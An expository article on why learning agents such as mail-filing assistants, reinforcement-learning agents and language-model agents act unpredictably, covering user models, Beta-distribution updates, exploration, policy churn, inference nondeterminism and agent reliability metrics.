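# How Learning Agents Become Predictable to Their Users, and What User Models Contribute

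## Learning agents, user models and the meaning of predictability

A learning agent is a computer program that acts on someone's behalf and changes how it acts as it gathers experience. Such programs have sorted mail and scheduled meetings since the early 1990s. Newer ones run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and some of them carry out whole tasks on the web. An agent is predictable to the extent that its user can tell in advance what it will do or whether it will succeed. Ordinary software is mostly predictable without special effort. A user who types "site" into a word processor can be confident about which letters will appear, but a user who says the word to a dictation program may get "site", "cite" or "sight" (Jameson, 2009, *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing*). Learning makes prediction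 harder still, because an agent may not act today as it did last week.

### A mail assistant that learns from corrections

An assistant that files incoming mail is one example of a learning agent. Its user keeps folders such as Receipts and Travel. When a message arrives, the assistant moves it to a folder, suggests a folder and waits, or leaves the message alone. If it picks the wrong folder, the user drags the message to the right one, and the correction affects what the assistant does next time.

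*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a working prototype of such a program, a "mail clerk" built at the MIT Media Laboratory. The program watches its user handle mail and stores a description of each situation with the action she took. The description consists of features that the programmers chose by hand, including the sender, the people copied in, the keywords in the subject line and whether she has replied. When a new message comes in, the program measures the message's distance from each stored case. A feature counts for more in that distance if it has gone with particular actions in the past, so if everything from one sender has ended up in one folder, the sender counts heavily. The program then takes the closest few cases, for instance five, scores each action among them based on the distances of the cases in which the user took it, and selects the action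 with the highest score.

The program also attaches a confidence to its choice:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n/N)

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest stored case with the chosen action, and n₁ is the number of such cases among the closest N. The corresponding values for cases with any other action are d₂ and n₂, and n is the number of the N cases that are close enough to count. A negative result becomes zero. The program suggests the action if the result is above the "tell-me" threshold, and goes ahead without asking if it is above the higher "do-it" threshold. The user sets both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so she can demand more confidence for actions that are hard to undo.

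A hypothetical example shows how one correction can change what the assistant does. A hotel bill arrives, and of the five closest past cases, four were filed under Receipts, the nearest at distance 0.2, and one under Travel, at distance 0.5. The confidence in Receipts is 0.9, above the do-it threshold of 0.8, so the assistant files the bill there silently. The user moves it to Travel. The next day, an identical bill arrives from another branch of the hotel. The corrected case, at distance 0.3, has now replaced one of the four Receipts cases among the five closest. With three cases for Receipts and two for Travel, the confidence in Receipts falls to about 0.56, so the assistant suggests Receipts and waits instead of filing the bill itself.

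In this example, the assistant is the agent. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes and remembers, and its history is everything it has observed and done so far, including stored cases. The mail clerk's policy is a fixed procedure, but its behaviour changes because the history that the procedure uses keeps changing. The program adds new cases, deletes the oldest when its memory is full, and periodically recomputes each feature's weight. In other agents, learning changes the policy itself.

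The mail clerk learns from feedback mostly by adding cases. The feedback may be indirect, when the user ignores a suggestion and does something else, or explicit, when she looks through the report of automatic actions and marks one as unwanted. She can also teach the program by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder. The program stores this message as a case that matches any message from that person.

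When they published, Maes and Kozierok had tested the mail clerk only on simulated users. Their fuller results come from a related program that scheduled meetings. Seven copies of it, also with simulated users, worked through several months' worth of invitations and conflicts. Their predictions became mostly correct, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The design depends on this last result, because the thresholds protect the user only if confidence falls when the program is about to make a mistake. Maes and Kozierok expected the program to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

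### Acquiring a user model and applying it

The mail clerk is one of what Jameson (2008), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, calls user-adaptive systems, which are interactive systems that adapt their behaviour to individual users through two processes. In user model acquisition, the system learns or infers a user model from information about the user. This model represents the user's goals, preferences, knowledge or likely behaviour. In user model application, the system uses the model to decide what to do in the current situation. One of Jameson's examples is I-EMS, a later research prototype that also sorts mail. I-EMS learns a set of sorting rules, which form its user model, from the content and time stamps of the messages in the user's folders. It then applies these rules to identify the most likely folder for each new message.

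A user model of this sort can contain very little. Sorting rules need not include anything about who the user is or why she keeps bills apart from itineraries. The mail clerk's user model is hard even to identify, because the clerk relies on stored cases and statistics over them and has no separate description of the user. Acquiring a model and applying it can also fail independently. The assistant may acquire a wrong model because the user put three hotel bills under Receipts only for that month's expense claim. Or it may apply a sound model badly and treat a hotel chain's newsletter as a bill.

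Early user models were largely built by hand. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, presented Grundy, a program that recommended novels. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words and filled in the rest from stereotypes, clusters of traits that tend to occur together. From the first name John, it inferred that the user was a man, and from this that he liked suspense and fast plots and disliked romance. It also rated how certain each inference was. Grundy could revise its stereotypes with experience, so the later shift to learned models was not a complete break. Middleton (2002), in the review *Interface agents*, describes this shift as a general move from the static, hand-crafted user models of the 1980s to models that programs of the 1990s, including Maes's, derived from watching behaviour. According to the survey *User Modeling in the Era of Large Language Models*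 (2023), representation learning, in which a system learns its own compact encoding of each user from data, then became a prevailing approach until language models arrived.

In assistants built on language models, the user model is often plain text. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), another survey, separates persona-based models, which describe the user and often enter the agent's instructions, from response-based models, which capture how users evaluate candidate outputs. For the mail assistant, a persona-based model might be a note that the user files hotel bills under Travel, and a response-based model might be a record of the suggestions she has accepted or refused. Such models increasingly steer actions as well as wording. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), for example, reviews web agents that plan tasks according to habits stored in memory. One design, in *Enabling Personalized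 Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025), relies on the profile as a stable representation of the user, while a language model continuously refines it from new conversations. These aims conflict, because a profile that changes to keep up with the user does not stay fixed for her to learn.

### The user's model of the agent

The user also has a mental model of the assistant, which is her idea of how it works and what it will do. This is easy to confuse with the assistant's model of her. The heading "Models of what, held by whom?" in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 National Research Council report, sums up the difference.

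An accurate user model does not by itself make an agent predictable. Suppose the user thinks the assistant sorts by sender, but it has learned to give most weight to words in the subject line. The user model may be excellent and the filing nearly always right, but she will still be surprised when a message from her bank with "itinerary" in its subject goes to Travel. Now suppose a much cruder assistant puts all mail from unknown senders into a folder called Later. It has almost no user model and files badly, yet anyone who has used it for a day can predict what it will do with the next stranger's message. An accurate user model can still help with prediction, because if the assistant reliably does what the user would have done, she can predict it from her own habits even if she doesn't know how it works.

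Maes and Kozierok saw a learning agent's slow start as an advantage for predictability. An agent that begins with few abilities and adds to them gradually gives its user time to form a mental model of how it decides. Because it reasons from stored cases, it can also explain a suggestion by pointing to similar messages the user has handled before. The argument is plausible, but their tests used simulated users, which have no mental models, so the tests could neither support nor refute it.

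### What a user may want to predict

Jameson's 2008 chapter defines predictability as the extent to which a user can predict the effects of her actions. Comprehensibility is the extent to which she can understand what the system does or has a clear picture of how it works. Controllability is the extent to which she can bring about or prevent particular actions or states of the system if she wants to. Some writers call comprehensibility "transparency", but Jameson avoids that word because it has another, incompatible meaning. In computing, it often describes machinery that the user never notices.

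The definition of predictability fits a button better than it fits the mail assistant, which acts when a message arrives, whatever its user is doing. In his 2009 article, Jameson describes the problem broadly enough to cover an agent that works unattended, as difficulty in predicting the system's actions in a particular situation or in assessing its ability to perform particular tasks.

Jameson treats predictability and comprehensibility together because much the same things threaten both, but a system can have one without the other. The user may have noticed that everything from her landlord goes into one folder, and so can predict where the next message will go without knowing why. Or she may understand the nearest-case procedure perfectly but be unable to predict its result, because she cannot run it in her head over several hundred stored messages.

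How much prediction does she need? Jameson distinguishes three levels of detail, and the mail assistant has a use for each.

The most detailed thing a user can predict is the system's exact layout and response. Skilled users of a stable interface can operate it quickly and accurately with almost no attention, but even a minor change can then cause errors or make such use impossible. If the assistant shows three suggested folders as buttons and reorders them for every message, a user who is used to finding Receipts on the left will misfile mail. Reordering may well make the assistant better at its task by putting the most likely folder first, but it also makes the assistant harder to operate without looking.

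A user may care only about whether an agent succeeds at a specific subtask. Someone who delegates filing invoices does not need to foresee each move, but she does want to know whether the invoices will be where the accountant looks for them. Even with a single product, a user may be able to predict success better without being able to predict the agent's exact actions any better. MailCat, a mail filter that Middleton reviews, reached 60 to 80 per cent accuracy when it offered one folder and 80 to 98 per cent when it offered three. With three choices, the user can be much more confident that the right folder is among them, but she has more to read and no better idea which three will appear.

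The broadest level is overall competence, or how good the system is at its work in general. Misjudging it in either direction causes problems. A user who overrates the assistant may leave it in charge of her mail during a holiday and miss a deadline, while one who underrates it keeps filing by hand. Jameson adds that a lifelike character on the screen can raise users' expectations well beyond what the system can do, including how well it understands them.

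Which level matters depends on the task and the user's skill, and sometimes none does. Jameson observes in the 2009 article that nobody minds if a search engine returns an unexpected page, as long as the page is useful. Unpredictability becomes a problem when users have to plan around what the system will do or want to find something it has put away, and filing mail involves a lot of both.

### Foreseeing a change without being able to prevent it

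A user can be able to predict what a system will do without being able to control it. Jameson's example is Smart Menus, a feature that Microsoft introduced with Windows 2000. It initially hid rarely used menu options. When a user selected a hidden option, the option moved into the main part of the menu, and it dropped out again later if she did not select it often enough. A user who clicked on a previously unused option could therefore predict with certainty that it would move, but she had no control over whether it did.

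Jameson also reports a field study by McGrenere, Baecker and Booth that bears on how much users mind this. Experienced users of Word 2000 worked for several weeks with a variant in which they added and removed menu functions themselves. Jameson calls such a system adaptable, as opposed to adaptive, because the user does the tailoring. Most participants came to prefer the variant to Smart Menus, although attitudes varied a good deal. The result suggests that people value control over an interface, but the study cannot separate control from predictability, because a menu that only the user changes also doesn't change unexpectedly.

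Like prediction, control comes at several levels. A one-page scheme in *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals* (Jameson, 2005) lists three levels of control alongside the three levels of predictability: control over specific behaviours, the content of the user model, and the overall mode of operation. In the mail assistant, these would mean stopping one message from being moved, deleting the inference that hotel bills are receipts, and switching off automatic filing.

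The mail clerk's thresholds give users the broad kind of control, and the result is the opposite of the Smart Menus case. A user can set the do-it threshold for filing so high that the program never moves a message unasked. She can then veto anything it does but still has no way of knowing which folder it will propose for the next hotel bill.

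## Why a learning agent acts differently in the same situation

On Monday a mail assistant files a hotel bill without asking. On Tuesday another bill arrives from the same hotel with the same subject line, and the assistant asks where to put it. The two situations look the same to the user. The assistant's memory or learned weights may have changed overnight, or it may have chosen partly at random. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

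### The inputs to an action

One can write an agent's action a as a function of four inputs:

a = f(o, h, θ, z)

Here o is what the agent observes now, such as the new message. The history h includes stored cases and notes. The learned parameters θ (theta) are numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. Chance, z, is anything that can differ between two runs when the other three inputs are the same, such as a random draw or a rounding error. The user model is part of h if it consists of counts or written notes, and part of θ if training has built it into the weights.

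*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of methods by which one agent predicts another, uses a more compact form, P(a|H), for the probability that an agent chooses action a after history H, which includes the current observation. An agent's choices are deterministic if, after every history, some action has probability 1. In the survey's simplest example, its behaviour is fixed if these probabilities depend only on the latest observation. An agent can have either property without the other. The mail clerk described earlier is deterministic, because the same stored cases always lead to the same choice, but its behaviour is not fixed. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide how to handle each message would have fixed behaviour but random choices.

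Albrecht and Stone also warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the predictor doesn't know which parts of the history matter. Users are usually in this position. They can see most of o and remember some of h, but they have no access to θ or z.

A developer can find out by experiment why an assistant acted differently on Monday and Tuesday. She saves a copy of its memory and weights and runs the same message through that copy a hundred times. Any variation in the action must come from chance. If the action never varies, she can combine Monday's memory with Tuesday's weights, or the reverse, to see which of the two changed it.

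### One rejection, a different action

The effect of memory is easier to calculate if the assistant keeps counts instead of the mail clerk's stored cases. Suppose the assistant estimates how likely the user is to accept it filing a hotel bill in Receipts without asking. It files the bill if the estimate is at least 0.55 and asks otherwise.

The assistant describes the probability of acceptance with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's two parameters here work like counts of acceptances and rejections, and its mean is the first parameter divided by their sum. An assistant might start from Beta(1,1), which treats every probability as equally likely. After two acceptances and one rejection, the distribution is Beta(3,2). Its mean is 0.6, so the assistant files the next bill.

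The user moves that bill out of Receipts. The distribution becomes Beta(3,3), with a mean of 0.5, and the assistant asks about the next bill even though it is identical. The estimate fell by only 0.1, but that took it below the threshold for filing without asking. If the user answers that Receipts is fine, the distribution becomes Beta(4,3), with a mean of 0.57, and the assistant files the following bill silently. The user could reasonably call the assistant erratic for filing, asking and filing again over three identical bills, even though it applied the same rule each time and nothing was random.

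How much a single correction matters depends on how much evidence is behind the estimate. The figures in this example come from a slide by Jameson (2001), in *User-Adaptive and Other Smart Adaptive Systems*, which compares Beta(3,2) with Beta(12,8). Both have a mean of 0.6. One rejection turns the second into Beta(12,9), with a mean of 0.57, so the mail assistant would carry on filing and would start to ask only after another rejection. The sum of the two parameters is the equivalent sample size, or the number of observations that the estimate is worth. If that sum is n and the mean is m, then a new response x, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, changes the mean to

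m + (x − m) / (n + 1)

The change gets smaller as n grows.

A learning agent can also use evidence from other users. In Jameson's slides, the starting distribution summarises data from previous users, and the system can learn how strongly each part of its model should respond to a new one. In his experiment, people carried out instructions, presented singly or in bundles, sometimes alongside a second task. A general model built on 31 people served as the starting point for the next person. Adapting that model to the individual improved predictions of how long she would take, but for predicting her errors, the best policy could be not to adapt at all. This is only one experiment, but if the result holds for other user models, some of the change in a learning agent has no benefit. A designer could then make the agent steadier without losing accuracy by giving those parts of the model a large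 equivalent sample size.

An agent's history can also change when the user has done nothing about hotel bills. The mail clerk's memory is limited, so a month of heavy newsletter traffic could push out the old cases that had kept hotel bills in Receipts. The user would have no reason to connect the newsletters with where hotel bills now go.

### Deliberate exploration

An assistant that always files hotel bills under Receipts never learns whether the user would have preferred Travel. Many learning agents therefore sometimes take an action that does not currently look best, to learn from the result. Researchers call this exploration, and it deliberately adds randomness to the agent's behaviour.

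In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. If ε is 0.1 and the only actions are filing and asking, the random pick matches the usual action half the time, so the assistant departs from its usual action on 5 per cent of messages, with no pattern for the user to learn.

Thompson sampling, introduced in a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, makes the randomness of an agent's choices depend on its uncertainty. For each message, the assistant draws a number from its Beta distribution and acts as if that number were the true acceptance rate. If it files hotel bills when the draw exceeds 0.55, it files about 61 per cent of them with Beta(3,2). After one rejection, with Beta(3,3), it files about 41 per cent.

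The sampler responds to a correction more gradually than the threshold rule, which switches from always filing to never filing, but its next action is harder to predict. Someone who could read the assistant's memory would predict the threshold rule perfectly, but would be right about the sampler only about six times in ten. The sampler becomes more predictable with evidence. It files 68 per cent of the time with Beta(12,8) and more than 90 per cent with Beta(120,80), although both have a mean of 0.6. If the user's real acceptance rate is close to 0.55, however, the sampler can keep switching between filing and not filing for a very long time. With epsilon-greedy, the rate of exploration stays the same however much evidence there is, unless the designer lowers ε.

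### Policy churn

Learning can also change θ, and in neural networks this causes far more variation than most specialists expected. The evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. One was a version of DQN (deep Q-network), in which a neural network estimates the value of every action in every state. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

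To measure how much a policy π changes when an update turns it into π′, they used the total variation distance. In a state s it is

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

W is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, from 0 to 1. In the mail example, one rejection gives W = 1 for the threshold rule and about 0.2 for the Thompson sampler. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so W is 1 if that action changes and 0 if it doesn't. For such a policy, the average of W over many states is the share of states in which the preferred action has changed.

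In DQN on Atari, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states, although each update used only 32 recorded steps of play. A full training run has about ten million updates, so the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. For comparison, when Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the network changed its label for the average image about ten times during all of training.

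Much of the change brought no improvement. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states at every update, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal. Schaul and colleagues called this policy churn. They asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10 per cent of states. The measured value was one, but the practitioners' median answer was 1,000, with a range from one to a million.

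To find the cause of the churn, the researchers tested possible explanations one by one. Some games have buttons that do the same thing, so the agent might merely have been switching between equivalent actions, but adding redundant buttons made little difference. The changing stream of experience was not the main cause either, because churn persisted when they trained on data from a single frozen policy. It also persisted when they replaced the network's own moving estimates with the returns the agent had actually received. Churn fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with linear function approximation, which estimates value as a weighted sum of features.

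An agent's choice also changes more easily when its best actions have nearly equal estimated values. A training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest, by artificially lowering the values of inferior actions, reduced churn substantially. In the mail example too, a small change in an estimate has a large effect only near the point where the action switches. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that churn comes from the combination of a noisy learning process and a network in which any update can affect every state, and the experiments support this well.

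Much of the churn did not lower the score. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, most of the late changes happened while the ball was still high and the exact move hardly mattered. Such changes may still matter to a user. Suppose Receipts and Travel are equally acceptable folders for hotel bills, so the assistant earns the same reward for either. It can alternate between them without losing reward, but the user has to search both. If the reward depends only on whether she accepts each action, nothing in training discourages the alternation.

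These percentages come from game-playing agents in training. An assistant doesn't have to expose its user to every update, and updating less often doesn't always make each change larger. In the game Skiing, the policy differed from its immediate successor almost as much as from the policy 100 updates later, but in Gravitar the differences accumulated.

### Reducing churn

The mechanism is clearer in a formula from Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. Suppose an update trains the network on state s and action a, where its estimate Q(s, a) had an error of δ. For some other state s̄ and action ā, the estimate changes by approximately

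ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ α · ∇Q(s̄, ā)ᵀ ∇Q(s, a) · δ

The learning rate α sets the size of the update. The middle term measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. If the agent keeps its values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action, that term is zero for every other entry, so a correction about hotel bills changes nothing else. In a network, the term is rarely zero, so the same correction also slightly shifts the values for airline newsletters. If two folders were nearly tied for one of those newsletters, the agent now files it in a different folder.

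Tang and Berseth show that churn can also reinforce itself, because unintended changes in the value estimates alter the policy, and changes in the policy alter the values used in the next update. Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises the network when its outputs for those states differ from its previous version's. In tests with six learning algorithms, it reduced churn and usually improved scores. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The limit covers only the states in the current batch, so churn can exceed the limit undetected on other states. On a simulated walking robot, PPO with a network four times the usual width scored about 3,014 on average without CHAIN and about 4,917 with it. The gains were less consistent when the algorithms learned from fixed datasets, and a few scores fell.

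Schaul and colleagues had found a reason for caution, because churn also helps agents explore. Their agents often learned well without random actions (ε = 0), apparently because the constantly changing policy tried enough different actions on its own. When the agent acted on an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates, performance sometimes dropped. Without either source of exploration, performance collapsed in most games.

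The two sets of results are compatible if agents need some churn but produce much more than they need. A further experiment by Schaul and colleagues supports this: when the copy of the agent that chose its actions was refreshed only about every 1,000 updates, most of the exploration benefit remained. An assistant could therefore keep learning in the background while its user deals with a copy that stays the same for long periods. None of these studies tested whether users would find such an assistant easier to predict.

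*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) also proposes delaying changes to the policy, but the delay depends on how learning progresses. The target policy stays fixed until the value estimates stop changing much. On Four Rooms, a small maze, ordinary PPO changed its policy in response to early value estimates that were badly wrong. The new policy then avoided the parts of the maze where it would have found the data to correct those estimates, and around iteration 80 the agent abruptly lost much of what it had learned. The proposed method kept its first target policy until round 30. But a second policy collects data in the meantime, so a user would benefit only if she dealt with the policy that stays fixed.

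Chance during training has a more lasting effect. A network usually starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so two agents trained in the same way can end up with different θ. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three simulated cheetahs trained with identical set-ups. One began its run with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

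QED, the method of Hussing and colleagues, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is now a temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so a given disagreement about values has less effect on the choice. They prove that if the temperature in a state is at least 1/κ times the largest disagreement between two runs' values, for a constant κ, the two policies differ by at most 2κ in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A single run doesn't have the other run's values, so QED estimates the disagreement from two value networks trained side by side.

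On 18 simulated control tasks, QED made runs diverge about 100 times less, and the simulated cheetahs all began with the same wide jump. The agents needed somewhat more experience to train, and the strictest settings reduced performance by about 5 per cent with one base algorithm and by more than 10 per cent with another.

Agents from different training runs can have identical policies and still be unpredictable. If two agents both choose evenly at random, for example, nobody can predict what either will do. Hussing and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the agents' actions, and found that these had also become more similar. A user would benefit when a developer retrains her assistant, because she would not have to relearn how it behaves.

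### When learning settles

Some learning agents do stop changing under certain conditions. In Q-learning with a table, the simple ancestor of DQN, the value estimates converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the environment is stationary, meaning that the rewards and the effects of actions follow the same probabilities throughout. The step sizes, which set how far each new observation moves an estimate, must also shrink at the right rate. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can recover from any bad start, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. Steps of 1/t, where t counts the observations, meet both requirements. The mean of the Beta distribution moves in steps of 1/(n + 1), which is why it steadies as evidence accumulates.

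Even after an agent's value estimates have settled, its preferred action can keep switching if two actions are equally good. Schaul and colleagues construct a case with two actions of nearly equal value in which every update reverses the preference, because the estimate the agent has just raised is always the higher one. The agent will also keep acting at random after its estimates have settled unless its exploration fades.

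Neural networks have weaker guarantees. Proofs that very large networks can fit their training data perfectly rely on random starting weights, which give the training problem a well-behaved structure. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning violates this assumption, because the network has to keep learning new data from weights shaped by earlier data. Smaller steps still help in practice. When Schaul and colleagues gradually cut the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value in Catch, less churn remained after the agent had learned the game.

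A user who changes her mind breaks the stationarity condition. The accumulated evidence that kept the assistant's behavior steady then makes it slower to adapt. Suppose she starts a new job and wants hotel bills filed under Travel from now on. An assistant with Beta(3,2) stops filing them under Receipts after one rejection, while one with Beta(120,80) stops only after 19 rejections in a row.

A designer can avoid this by keeping the step size constant, for instance at 0.1, so that old evidence gradually loses weight. The assistant then responds to a new habit within a few messages, however long it has been running, but its estimate never settles. If a user accepts 70 per cent of its filings, the estimate will hover around 0.7. Three rejections in a row, which will sometimes happen by chance, will then lower it to 0.51 and make the assistant start asking. No step size removes this problem,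 because a short run of chance rejections looks the same as the start of a new habit.

Networks can also fail by ceasing to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and a stronger successor, Rainbow, could lose the ability to update their weights usefully when the environment kept changing. Nearly all of the network's units had come to output only zero. In the extreme, an assistant in this state would be very consistent, filing hotel bills under Receipts however often the user moved them. Users also change in response to the agent, so even a person with steady preferences may be a changing environment.

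### Language-model agents with fixed weights

An assistant built on a language model often has fixed weights between releases, but its behaviour can still change from day to day because its history changes. At each step the model receives a context that may include its instructions, the new message, the recent conversation and notes that the surrounding software retrieves from stored memory. For example, if the software adds a note that the user files hotel bills under Travel, that note can change where the assistant files every later hotel bill.

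The Beta counts give each correction a definite weight, but a note has no fixed amount of influence on a language model. A note can also stop having any influence without anyone deleting it. If the software retrieves only the five notes that seem most relevant, several new notes about a trip to Lisbon could displace the one about hotel bills, and the assistant might go back to Receipts. To the user, it would seem to have forgotten something she taught it, although she could still find the note.

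Some learning within a context can be stable in theory. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses a model with fixed parameters that uses the rewards for its earlier answers to improve later ones. If its step sizes shrink as c/t, with c small enough, the effect of changing one past reward fades to zero. Similarly, a single rejection shifts a Beta distribution less when it already has many observations. But the theorem describes an idealised learner, and stored notes need not lose influence this way. A mistaken note from last year enters the context as prominently as ever each time the software retrieves it.

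The model generates text partly at random. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally draws one according to those probabilities. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same context should give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

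### Different answers at temperature zero

A learning agent can act differently in the same situation because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the results can determine which one it chooses.

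*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He and published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and its routines group additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the paper shows that this is not the main cause. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on such a processor, gives exactly the same result each time.

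To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, now has a deterministic mode that builds on this work, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

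*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the output, just as batch size can. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the steps that follow.

A rounding difference can affect an agent's behavior beyond a single answer. If it tips the assistant from asking about a bill to filing it, the filed bill becomes part of the assistant's history and may influence how it treats the next one. The difference that began in z is then stored in h, and rerunning the original message under deterministic inference will not remove it. Deterministic inference guarantees the same output only for exactly the same context, and a working assistant's context changes with almost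 every message. If a correction reaches its memory between Monday and Tuesday, the assistant may treat Tuesday's bill differently from Monday's.

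## Measuring how predictable an agent is

A mail assistant can treat identical messages identically and still surprise its user. Suppose it counts the characters in each message, divides by three, and uses the remainder to choose between the folders Receipts, Travel and Later. If a developer runs the same hotel bill through it a hundred times, it picks the same folder every time. But a bill one character longer goes to a different folder, and the user doesn't count characters, so she can only guess where the next bill will go.

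This assistant is perfectly consistent, meaning that it gives the same result whenever it repeats a task under the same conditions, but it is almost completely unpredictable. Many agents can also report their confidence, which may or may not be higher when they succeed than when they fail. Suppose an assistant picks at random, with equal odds, between the right folder and a wrong one, and reports 50 per cent confidence each time. Its stated odds are accurate, but its choices vary between runs, and because its confidence is the same for every message, it doesn't help the user decide which ones to check.

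In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed twelve measures of reliability for agents built on language models. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which engineers assess how a system fails as well as how often. Four of the measures concern consistency, three concern the agent's self-reported confidence, and the rest cover robustness to changed conditions and the safety of the agent's actions. They call the confidence measures "predictability", but these test whether an agent's own ratings identify its likely failures. A user may still be unable to foresee those failures.

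### Consistency of outcomes, steps and costs

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task K times and records the share of runs that succeed, p̂. The score for the task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p̂(1 − p̂). Variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)², so a task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly.

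Two assistants can have the same ordinary accuracy score, 80 per cent, but differ in how predictable they are. Suppose the first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20. Every task has a success rate of 1 or 0, so the assistant's consistency is 1. The second completes each task with probability 0.8, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Over five runs, it will complete nearly all 100 tasks at least once but only about 33 of them every time. A user can learn which 20 tasks the first assistant fails and do them herself, but she has to check everything the second one does.

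A high score does not mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1. The agent can fail in different ways and still get this score. If an assistant misfiles a bill under Travel on one run and under Later on the next, the two runs count as identical because both are failures.

The score also depends on accuracy. An agent with average success rate a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.36 at 80 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Agents that succeed about half the time therefore have the most room to be inconsistent, and a very accurate agent automatically gets a high score.

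The study's preprint used a faulty formula, and its figures are still in circulation. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's website for the results, explains the mistake. The preprint divided each task's variance by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, but it estimated the variance with the formula for inferring a population's variance from a sample. For pass-or-fail results, this estimate is K/(K − 1) times the maximum, where K is the number of runs, or 1.25 times with five runs. The ratio was therefore above 1 whenever the runs disagreed, so the score came out negative and the program set it to zero. A task that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded twice.

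The choice of variance estimate, to which Princeton attributes the error, explains only part of it. A pass-or-fail task with a given success rate has only one possible variance, p̂(1 − p̂), so the ordinary variance would also have given a ratio of exactly 1 and a score of zero. The correction works because the final version also divides by 0.25. In effect, the preprint measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is a much harsher test. *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used the old formula for its outcome consistency range of 30 to 75 per cent.

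A smaller problem with the corrected score is that five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's success rate. For a true success rate p and K runs, random error in the estimate raises the average score by 4p(1 − p)/K, so more runs reduce the excess. With five runs, the assistant that completes every task with probability 0.8 would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and one that completes every task with probability 0.5 would average 0.20 instead of 0.

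Two runs can also reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes in two ways. The first measures how far the proportions of each type of action differ between runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions. The second counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases the consistency score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs. If an assistant searches old mail, reads the bill and files it on one run, and reads, searches and files on the next, the proportions are identical and the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements, and each sequence has three actions, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

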